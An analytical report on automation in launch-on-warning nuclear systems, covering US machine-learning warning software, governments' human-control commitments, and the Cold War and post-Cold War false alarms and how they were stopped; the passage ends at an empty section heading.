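# How automation can fail in launch-on-warning nuclear systems, and which failures engineering or training can fix

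## What is launch on warning, and which of its steps are automated?

Launch on warning is a nuclear posture that lets a state fire its missiles after its sensors report an attack and before the attacking warheads land. It exists mainly because of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed silos. An adversary knows where the silos are and might destroy them in a first strike, so a government that wants to be sure of using those missiles must be ready to launch within minutes of an alarm. Unlike bombers, ballistic missiles can't turn back, so launching in response to a false alarm (a warning of an attack that isn't happening) would start the war the missiles are meant to deter.

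Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, communication links, computers, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear response. Computers have done part of this work since the early 1960s. The US military is now adding machine learning to the warning stage, and officials and arms control specialists disagree about how far this should go.

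### Three ways to answer an attack

US documents use the terms "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" inconsistently. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified US records, traced their usage. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and the ICBMs, used "launch under attack" more narrowly. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and critic of the posture, senior commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though they would not have waited for evidence of mass destruction. A State Department official writing in 1958 meant a launch while bombs were already falling. This report uses "launch on warning" as the Joint Chiefs defined it, because the first warhead's arrival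 is a useful dividing line.

A state can also wait until after impact and retaliate with whatever forces survive, which planners call riding out the attack. Soviet defence officials valued this option because it gave their leaders time to decide how to respond.

Launch on warning also differs from pre-emption. A state that pre-empts acts on strategic warning, which is intelligence that an adversary may be preparing to attack, for example by dispersing its forces or raising their alert level. Launch on warning depends on tactical warning, which is sensor evidence that missiles have already been launched.

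Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary who later ran the Defense Department under President Carter, argued for the benefits of launch on warning in 1970. He wrote that an attack on the Minuteman silos would be "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition if the Soviet Union could not count on catching the missiles inside. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, argued against launch on warning in 1979. He thought US warning systems were not good enough to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. He added that the retaliating missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied, and that their explosions could destroy later American missiles as they arrived. Even perfect sensors would have resolved only the first of these objections.

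### Who keeps the option

The United States has had launch under attack in its war plans since the late 1970s. George W. Bush, as a candidate, said that keeping so many weapons on high alert created unacceptable risks of accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack in US planning. The National Security Archive records that neither changed the posture. The policy that has lasted comes from President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, under which the United States would not rely on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner" but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it might launch on warning anyway. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stayed close to this, stating that the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not depend on it for a credible response.

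Outsiders have less evidence about Soviet strategy because there are few documents on it. Soviet officials at first ruled out launch on warning because their warning systems were too poor to support it. Blair argued that it became central once those systems improved. The Archive reads President Putin's remarks at the Valdai Discussion Club in October 2018 as strongly suggesting that Russia has such a posture today. Russia's published principles of nuclear deterrence, which Putin revised in November 2024, also suggest this, because they list reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use.

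China appears to be moving towards a launch-on-warning option. For several years, the US Defense Department's annual reports on Chinese military power have described work on what Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". This is an American judgement based on exercises, silo construction and new warning satellites, and it is less certain than the judgements about the United States and Russia. Britain and France rely mainly on submarines for deterrence and have no silo missiles that they would need to launch before an attack destroyed them.

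### One warning from detection to order

When a missile is launched, infrared sensors on satellites detect its hot exhaust. For half a century, the United States relied partly on Defense Support Program satellites for this. Albon (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, that the Space Force had just retired the last two. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) continues this work. Software on the ground joins successive detections into a track, a record of a moving heat source.

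Most tracks are not missiles. In *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article from the Space Force's procurement command, Sodders (2023) reported that personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. Sodders called the false ones "false alarms," but they are stray tracks at the very bottom of the chain, far below a warning that reaches a president. Even a real event may be a missile fired in a distant war rather than an attack on the United States.

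If the track still appears valid, the duty crews look for confirmation from radar. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, in practice infrared satellites and ground-based radar, should both report an attack before anyone treats it as real. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. The rule delays confirmation, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the radar's horizon.

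Reports from both kinds of sensor reach the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. According to Rautenbach (2022), in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, a study for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, analysts there must confirm and authenticate the alarm, then pass it to the national leadership if they judge it reliable. They must also work out the type of attack, the launch points and the likely points of impact, all within a few minutes. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, called the existing systems semi-automated, with machines that detect and track possible launches and people who interpret the results. She added that establishing that a launch is a threat is a separate task from establishing that it happened, and requires an understanding of the political and military situation.

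Senior officers then brief the president in an emergency conference and set out the options. If the president orders a launch, the order goes over the communication links to the crews, who check that it is genuine and carry it out.

| Step | What machines do | What people do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared detection | Detect heat, form tracks | Maintain and monitor the system | Automated |
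| Sorting of tracks | Compare each track with missile behaviour | Judge the tracks on their screens | Partly automated |
| Radar confirmation | Detect and follow objects, predict impact | Check the result against the satellite report | Partly automated |
| Assessment | Gather and display the data | Decide whether the warning is credible | Human, on machine-processed data |
| Conference and decision | Carry voice and data | Brief, choose, order or refuse | Human |
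| Order and launch | Transmit the order, run the launch sequence | Authenticate and execute | Human, with automated links |

The automated steps are in the upper half of the table, but most public worry about automation concerns the lower half, where people imagine a computer firing the missiles. The Soviet Union did build a partly automatic retaliation system, called Perimeter.

### How many minutes there are

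By the usual round figures, an ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine closer to shore may need only 10 to 15. According to declassified records, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars that the United States built in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' notice of impact. A 1975 RAND report obtained by the National Security Archive put the time from a president's decision until Minuteman missiles reached high altitude at "about seven minutes". Those two figures leave about eight minutes to assess the warning and decide whether to launch.

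| | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 min | about 10–15 min |
| From decision to Minuteman at high altitude | about 7 min | about 7 min |
| Left for everything before the decision | about 23 min | about 3–8 min |
| Left if the leader waits for radar | about 8 min | less than 3–8 min |

The times in the bottom two rows are longer than the time the leader has to decide. Decision time runs from when someone tells the leader of an attack to the last moment a launch order could take effect, and it is only what remains after detection, assessment and assembling the conference. For a submarine attack from close in, there may be none. The table gives only an order of magnitude, because the seven-minute figure describes the Minuteman force of 1975 and the radar figure describes even older equipment. Flight times depend on distance and physics,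 so no modernisation programme will lengthen them.

Before the first warning radar was running, the National Security Council's Planning Board pointed out that bombers could be recalled and missiles could not, and doubted that US doctrine would permit the launch of missiles "solely on the basis of information received from a warning system". In 1961 Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told Senator John Stennis that 15 minutes would be enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, transmit an order, and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. He still seems to have disliked the policy. A witness recalled him furiously telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it had to buy 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead. An unnamed critic in the Carter administration argued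 that the president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but, as a matter of policy, should not have to.

### Written rules, learned rules and the place of the person

"Automation" in this field covers two different technologies. In fixed-rule automation, engineers write the conditions themselves, such as "report a track if its brightness exceeds this value and its speed falls within that range". The rule may be bad, but an engineer can read it and, after a failure, can usually find the line that produced the output. In machine learning, engineers label past examples "missile" or "not a missile" and let a program adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. The resulting rule is spread over many parameters rather than written down, so engineers generally have to try a new input to know what the program will do with it.

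Machine learning can use patterns too faint or complex for anyone to specify, which appeals to a service that has thousands of tracks to sort each month. But it learns from examples, and nobody has examples of a large nuclear attack. Fixed rules don't guarantee safety either, since the famous false alarms of the Cold War came from fixed-rule systems and the hardware and people around them.

Rautenbach set out the usual scale of human involvement in automated systems. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of NORAD, argued that people should be on the loop rather than in it for the detection of attacks, complaining that sometimes "the human is the loop".

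The scale applies to each step, not to the whole system, and ignoring this causes a good deal of confusion. If software discards a track before any operator sees it, no person is in the loop for that track, whatever happens later in the president's conference. The president may have sole authority to launch and still know only about the tracks that the software did not discard.

### What the United States is adding

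The best-documented addition is software called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. In 2022 it won an internal Space Force competition, which provided $3 million of its $5.4 million budget. The defence company Northrop Grumman is the developer. The software's algorithms use dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. According to Sodders, in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the method could have cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real events.

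The result is impressive, but Sodders did not give the proportion of real to false tracks. If the study used the proportion that operators meet, only about 80 of the 100,000 tracks would have been real. Losing none of 80 is encouraging, but it does not establish that the software would lose none of 8,000, and it is even weaker evidence about missiles of a type that the training data did not include.

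The two public descriptions of the software also differ on whether operators see every track. Sodders wrote of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that the software filters some out before an operator sees them. John Stengel, the Northrop Grumman director in charge, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, in January 2024 that the system would mark a doubtful track as probably not a missile and still show it to the operator, who would make the decision. "I've never heard of replacing the human in these scenarios," he said. Both descriptions could be true of different versions, or of different thresholds in one version.

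The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Northrop Grumman aimed for the same date. In late 2026, Agahi still wrote that the company had been developing the software in 2024 and that it would help "if successful". The software is therefore best described as under development, with its operational use unconfirmed.

A larger programme, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), replaces the ground software that processes data from the infrared satellites. Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that runs the warning units, announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado had accepted FORGE's data processing for operations on 23 September 2025. The command promised more speed, accuracy and automation but did not mention machine learning. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and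 credited it with making the system more sensitive, so that it could detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". SciTec's press release is weak evidence of how much of the system is machine learning and what that part does, and it gives no error rates. A known drawback of greater sensitivity is more false tracks, as Stengel remarked about the sensors on the satellites themselves.

So far, FORGE is used only for regional warning and intelligence about missiles fired in a theatre of war. Space Systems Command, which handles procurement, expects it to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron by early 2027. The squadron's round-the-clock task, which the command calls "no-fail", is the most demanding part of the warning mission.

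Hundreds of new small missile-tracking and communication satellites in low orbit are also meant to supplement the few large ones farther out, but the effort has had problems. *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, a Bloomberg account carried by The Straits Times, describes an internal report from January 2026 in which the acting head of Air Force space procurement ranked the effort among the worst-performing Space Force programmes of 2025. He warned of "a high probability of discovering mission-critical defects only after satellites are on-orbit", and blamed a strategy that put delivery ahead of assured performance. The contractors say they are fixing the causes. The warning is about hardware and integration, not machine learning in particular, but any learning software downstream will have to work with the data these satellites send.

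The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that combines satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of missile and space threats (Peck, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Defense News, 11 September 2026). So far there is only a request for proposals, DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which gave companies until 24 September 2026 to reply. It set a limit of five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, with two seconds as the goal. It also required transparent reasoning, a record of where each piece of data came from, and a confidence score on every alert. The alerts had to support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or an automated workflow.

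Agahi took this request as a sign of where nuclear early warning is heading. That inference is reasonable, because the same satellites and radars provide both strategic and regional warning, but DIU did not mention nuclear forces in the request. The Pentagon's plan for joint command and control, which aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the services, provides a firmer link between conventional and nuclear systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI is central to the "make sense" part of that strategy and that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is integrating NC3, though this is only an intention set out in 2022.

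Rautenbach also considered machine learning for strategic warning, which would use software to predict an attack from troop movements, supply lines and communications before anything was launched. In a crude precedent from the early 1980s, the Soviet Union assigned some 300 operatives to watch 292 indicators of an American first strike and fed the results into a primitive computer model. Participants in a set of workshops held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found it hard to believe that a nuclear state would pre-empt based only on an algorithm's prediction. They expected leaders to wait until sensors detected an attack. Rautenbach doubted this, because a state that always waits for the sensors gains little from the prediction. No public evidence shows that any state has such a system working today.

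Two specialists, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, have cautioned against overestimating this progress. In June 2026 the online defence journal War on the Rocks asked them to revisit an article on AI and nuclear stability that they had published there in 2024. They judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They saw progress in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. This fits the developments described above, because most of the new warning software comes from general missile-warning programmes. It will reach the nuclear mission because the two missions share sensors, even though nobody has made nuclear AI a priority.

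### What governments have promised

The United States made the broadest commitment to human control in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Pranay Vaddi, who had been the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff, quoted it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. It promises that a person will stay in the loop wherever a step is "critical to informing and executing decisions" about starting or ending nuclear use, which are the president's to make. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment the same year. The word "informing" extends it to steps before the launch order, but the drafters did not specify how far back towards the warning it goes. An operator who looks at every track clearly satisfies the commitment. If a filter removes four out of five false tracks before the operator looks, compliance depends on whether the filtering counts as a critical action.

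The commitment seems to have met little opposition at the time. Chris McGuire, who worked on it at the White House, recalled in the same conversation that Defense Department staff in 2021 found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would hand nuclear decisions to a computer. He said it got into the review partly because they had other things to fight about. In his view, the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president, but AI belongs throughout the system, especially in early warning and detection, and people who summarise the policy as "no AI in NC3" have it badly wrong.

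In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. That sentence covers the decision itself but leaves out the earlier work of "informing" it. Vaddi called the joint statement much simpler and less expansive than the American one, and would not call it an agreement. Russia is a party to none of these statements. The UN General Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command and control in resolution 80/23 of December 2025, but the resolution, like Assembly resolutions on disarmament generally, binds no state.

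Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours arms reductions, called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. In the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he wrote that states have no agreed definitions or rules of conduct and no means of holding each other to account. He is right, but even a precise, enforceable rule that a person must decide would not give that person more time, a source of information independent of the machines, or a reason to doubt a screen that shows an attack with high confidence.

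### Rautenbach's division of the problem

Rautenbach's 2022 report is the clearest early attempt to describe those gaps. He divided the dangers of machine learning in nuclear command into technical flaws and problems between people and machines. The technical flaws were systems that do what their designers specified but not what they wanted, systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, systems that fail on inputs unlike their training data, and human bias carried over from that data. The problems between people and machines were automation bias (the habit of following a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself), the pressure created by machine speed, the gradual loss of human involvement in decisions, and overconfidence among commanders who believe their information is perfect.

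He thought better engineering could fix some of these flaws, but that others "may simply be inherent". He pointed out that even rigorously tested code contains between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per thousand lines, so a luxury car, which runs on about 100 million lines, would have 10,000 to 50,000 errors. Most coding errors are harmless, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A stronger argument is that the flaws make one another harder to detect. If nobody can see how a system reaches its output, nobody can routinely check it for bias or brittleness, and a fault may stay hidden until a crisis triggers it. Operators who have learned to trust the system are then poorly placed to notice the fault.

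He therefore rejected two remedies as inadequate, because he thought states would not keep AI out of nuclear command altogether and engineers could not eliminate its flaws. He had more hope for training, confidence-building measures between states, and above all a change in nuclear posture. He argued that having a human in the loop was worthwhile but could not address the problem by itself.

Much of Rautenbach's argument relied on analogies with video games, image classifiers, two airliner crashes and the American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. None of these is a nuclear warning system, which has more specialised crews, more varied sensors and a far rarer event to detect. His description of the flaws as "inherent" is also a guess about the technology of 2022, and it may hold for some of them and not for others. Speed fits awkwardly in his scheme. He filed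 it under the relations between people and machines, but most of the hurry in a nuclear warning comes from the missiles' flight time and the policy of launching before they land. Programming and training can't change either of these, which is why he looked to the policy. He reasoned that with more time, leaders could examine a machine's assessment before acting on it, however quickly the machine had produced it.

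## What caused past false alarms, and what stopped them?

Rautenbach took most of his examples from outside nuclear warning, but American and Soviet warning systems have also produced false alarms since 1960. Enough evidence survives on five of them to identify the fault and explain why nobody launched. Declassified memoranda and investigations for Congress cover the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 well. The evidence on the Soviet Union and Russia is thinner, so *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

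### The moon over Norway, 1960

On 5 October 1960 the new warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon and signalled that dozens of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and the radar sends many more pulses in that time. A computer that matches the echo to a recent pulse will therefore place the object far too close.

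NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that wants missiles taken off high alert. The alarm was doubted because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) adds only that officers quickly realized the report was false. Neither account says how long the alarm lasted or describes a repair, but engineers can remove this sort of fault because the moon's position is predictable.

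### Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon's command centre showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews prepared for take-off.

The attack was a simulation. NORAD was testing software on the same computer system that handled live warnings, and the test data appeared on the operational displays. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats this, but the Archive calls that account a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that his investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

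Crews could not dismiss this apparent attack as implausible, because it looked like the attacks in their training. But radar sites reported no missiles, and when satellites had still not confirmed the attack after six minutes, officials decided that they did not need to act immediately. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that a false alarm was very probable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* cites fairly calm relations with Moscow as another reason for the early scepticism.

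Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get one for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a $16 million off-site test facility, where programmers could try out software on a working copy of the warning computers without touching the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which reviewed federal programmes for Congress, concluded that this kind of alarm should not recur.

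### A 46-cent chip, 1980

NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defence Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter a timeline of the false alarms. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted on it. Early on 3 June it showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Four minutes later the display also showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for the first 12 minutes,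 then showed 200 missiles, and a little later 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The alarm lasted about half an hour.

The crews had good reasons to disbelieve the alert. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation by two senators for the Armed Services Committee, lists three: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, never showed any missiles.

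The first repair failed. NORAD installed software to catch the error, then ran the system in the same configuration to find the error's source. When the fault returned on 6 June, the new software did not identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

Later repairs dealt with the design as well as the chip:

- NORAD replaced the test message with an ordinary communications test that contained no missile counts.
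- New programs checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- NORAD added a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously had no way of seeing.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

These changes were sensible, and not having them had been a worse problem than the chip, since some component was bound to fail eventually. But they did not end false alarms. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and warned that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alarm. In 1985, GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known causes but that "the false events have not stopped".

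### How many warnings NORAD assessed

When data were ambiguous, the American command posts could hold three kinds of conference. Duty officers assessed the data in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater published counts of these conferences.

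| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

There were about seven routine conferences a day. Some dealt with natural phenomena that resembled a launch, and others with sensor changes that might produce odd data. About one in 37 of the 147 conferences on possible threats led to a threat assessment. GAO counted the alarm of 6 June 1980 as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that afternoon, put it below that level.

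Two of the four threat assessment conferences were the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. The other two began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the Pacific coast mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, the White House officer who argued against launch on warning that autumn. He wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The other conference followed a Soviet exercise near the Kuril Islands in March 1980. Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

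Before June 1980, nobody kept records of false data that originated in the computers and communication links. NORAD spokesmen guessed that such data appeared two or three times a year.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the total at five. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. The computer automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command, and Podvig thinks it reached the General Staff's command post. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The usual explanation for the false alarm is sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds.

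Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no malfunction. The crew could also see the picture from the satellites' sensors, which showed no launch. This was weaker evidence than a radar that detected nothing would have been, because the picture came from the same satellites as the alarm. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and that the new system was still unproven. Podvig does not say how long the alarm lasted or describe any repair.

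### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and crossed the field of view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. The radar detected a real rocket, which was much larger than anything previously launched from that site and followed a track resembling that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators.

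Accounts of what followed differ widely. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his "nuclear football", a portable command terminal, and prepared to retaliate. Russian satellites then showed no launches from the American missile fields, and the leadership declared a false alarm. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the terminal.

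Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminals that day. No knowledgeable source without an interest in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated a terminal to Yeltsin the day after. The first Russian news report claimed that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in that region, and the news agency withdrew the story within about an hour. No account gives a reliable duration for the alarm. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

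### What ended the alarms, and what engineers could repair

| Alarm | Source of the false signal | Main evidence against it | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Real echo, misread | Khrushchev's presence in New York | None described |
| 1979 | Test data in the live system | No detections by satellites or radars | Separate test facility |
| 1980 | Corrupted messages | No detections by sensors, inconsistent numbers | Error checks, new test message |
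| 1983 | Real light, misread | No launch in the picture, too few missiles | None described |
| 1995 | Real rocket, misread | No other launches seen by satellites | Better notification |

In 1979 and 1980, crews could identify the alarms as false by checking the satellites and radars, which were still giving correct readings because the false data had entered after them, in the computers and links. In 1960 and 1983, the sensor was the source of the error, and doubt that the attack scenario was plausible played a much larger part in stopping the alarm. The claim that satellites helped resolve the 1995 alarm rests on a disputed account of events.

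Engineers had the most success with faults inside the computers. A program can check an outgoing message against the data that went into it, but it has no such reference for an unfamiliar light or object in the sky. Engineers can add a rule for the moon or sunlit clouds once they know these cause false alarms, but that rule will not cover causes they have not yet discovered.

Even an obvious fix may come late. Test or training data had caused at least three false alarms before November 1979. In 1962 a test tape confused the operators of a radar in New Jersey. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar in the Far East ran the computer in training mode while showing his equipment to a visiting party official, and he didn't tell his superiors. The alarm about a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and an army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed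 impact. In March 1979 another Soviet computer treated an American missile trajectory used for calibration as real. Secrecy made it hard for the two countries to learn from each other's mistakes, and Podvig adds that secrecy inside the Soviet system hindered learning there too.

Crews who knew that their equipment often failed found it easy to doubt its signals, and their doubt was often justified. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. A much more reliable warning system would give crews less reason to doubt it, so better engineering can weaken a human safeguard.

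### How close did these alarms come to war?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the false data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. Starting the bombers' engines was a precaution to help them survive, and an attack would have required many more decisions. Peter Huessy, a defender of the land-based missile force, relied on their findings in the defence news site Warrior Maven to call claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated". He stressed that no missile attack conference had ever taken place. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais argues more broadly that most of the famous close calls were not very close and that caution and sound procedures deserve more credit than luck.

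Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, disagreed. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, when nervous officers might have launched bombers or taken more dangerous action. He saw the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in a system with many closely connected parts, and criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the system's design. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts that only one or two things went wrong in most incidents, so many were not a serious risk in themselves, but it is concerned that each failure removes a layer of protection.

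Officials were more worried in private than their public statements suggested. Brown told Carter that the June alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious", though he was sure the United States would take no offensive action on false information. He also feared that repeated false alarms might lead crews to ignore a real one. He wanted the repairs made with "a minimum of publicity". GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". A premature reaction could mean aircraft taking off, which is far short of a nuclear launch, but the Soviet Union might have noticed and responded. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of "a tremendous danger".

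In a famous story, Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. He wrote that Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive placed this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) placed it on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the total on SAC's display was close to 2,200. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so the story is poor evidence of how near the alarm came to the president.

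Podvig makes the strongest case against the alarming accounts of 1983 and 1995, because he looks at what Soviet procedures would have allowed after the alarm. In peacetime, the Soviet command system physically could not transmit a launch order. The leadership first had to issue a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered a launch. So the worst likely result of either alarm was a preliminary command, and there is no evidence that anyone considered issuing one in 1983.

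Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the right conclusion, but Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in one passage that procedure required Petrov to recommend a launch, and in another that it required him to report an attack. The second is much closer to Podvig's description of Petrov's post, which was several levels below anyone who could begin the launch procedure.

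Podvig's argument is convincing, with two limits. It relies partly on an absence of evidence, in a country that released few documents. The protection he describes also depended on the Soviet Union waiting for explosions before launching, which contradicts Bruce Blair's view that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans. If Podvig is right, the 1983 false alarm offers little reassurance about a state prepared to launch before impact. U.S. war plans already included that option during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Podvig writes that a Russian move to launch on warning would "definitely increase the danger" from false alarms.

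### Why survival does not give a probability

The chance of a mistaken launch depends on how often serious alarms occur and how likely each one is to get past every safeguard. The historical record gives a rough idea of the frequency but very little information about the safeguards, because they have never all failed. The absence of a launch after many alarms therefore doesn't show that the risk is small.

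Suppose each serious alarm has the same chance, *p*, of ending in a launch. The chance that *n* alarms in a row end harmlessly is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the four threat assessment conferences of 1979–80, that is 96 per cent if *p* is 1 in 100 and 66 per cent if *p* is 1 in 10. Four harmless outcomes are unsurprising in either case, although each alarm is ten times as likely to end in a launch in the second. Counting all 147 possible threats would nearly rule out a *p* of 1 in 10, but most of them hardly tested the later safeguards because duty officers dismissed them early.

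The historical record also has a selection effect, because if one of these alarms had led to a full nuclear exchange, there might be no historians left to record it. Researchers will therefore tend to find only averted cases, whether the risk was low or war was avoided by luck.

The risk per incident, *p*, is not constant either. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the chance of disaster grows with the number of incidents. This is true of the cumulative chance if each incident carries some risk, but a good repair may lower the risk of the next incident, and a crisis may raise it. Podvig found that Soviet officers could dismiss alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. Once such a crisis had begun, they would no longer have that reason to doubt an alarm.

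On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile that would strike near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. A test tape simulating a launch from Cuba had been running when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the radars that should have provided a second view were not operating. NORAD learned that the alarm was false when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

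## Why can a better detector still produce mostly false alarms?

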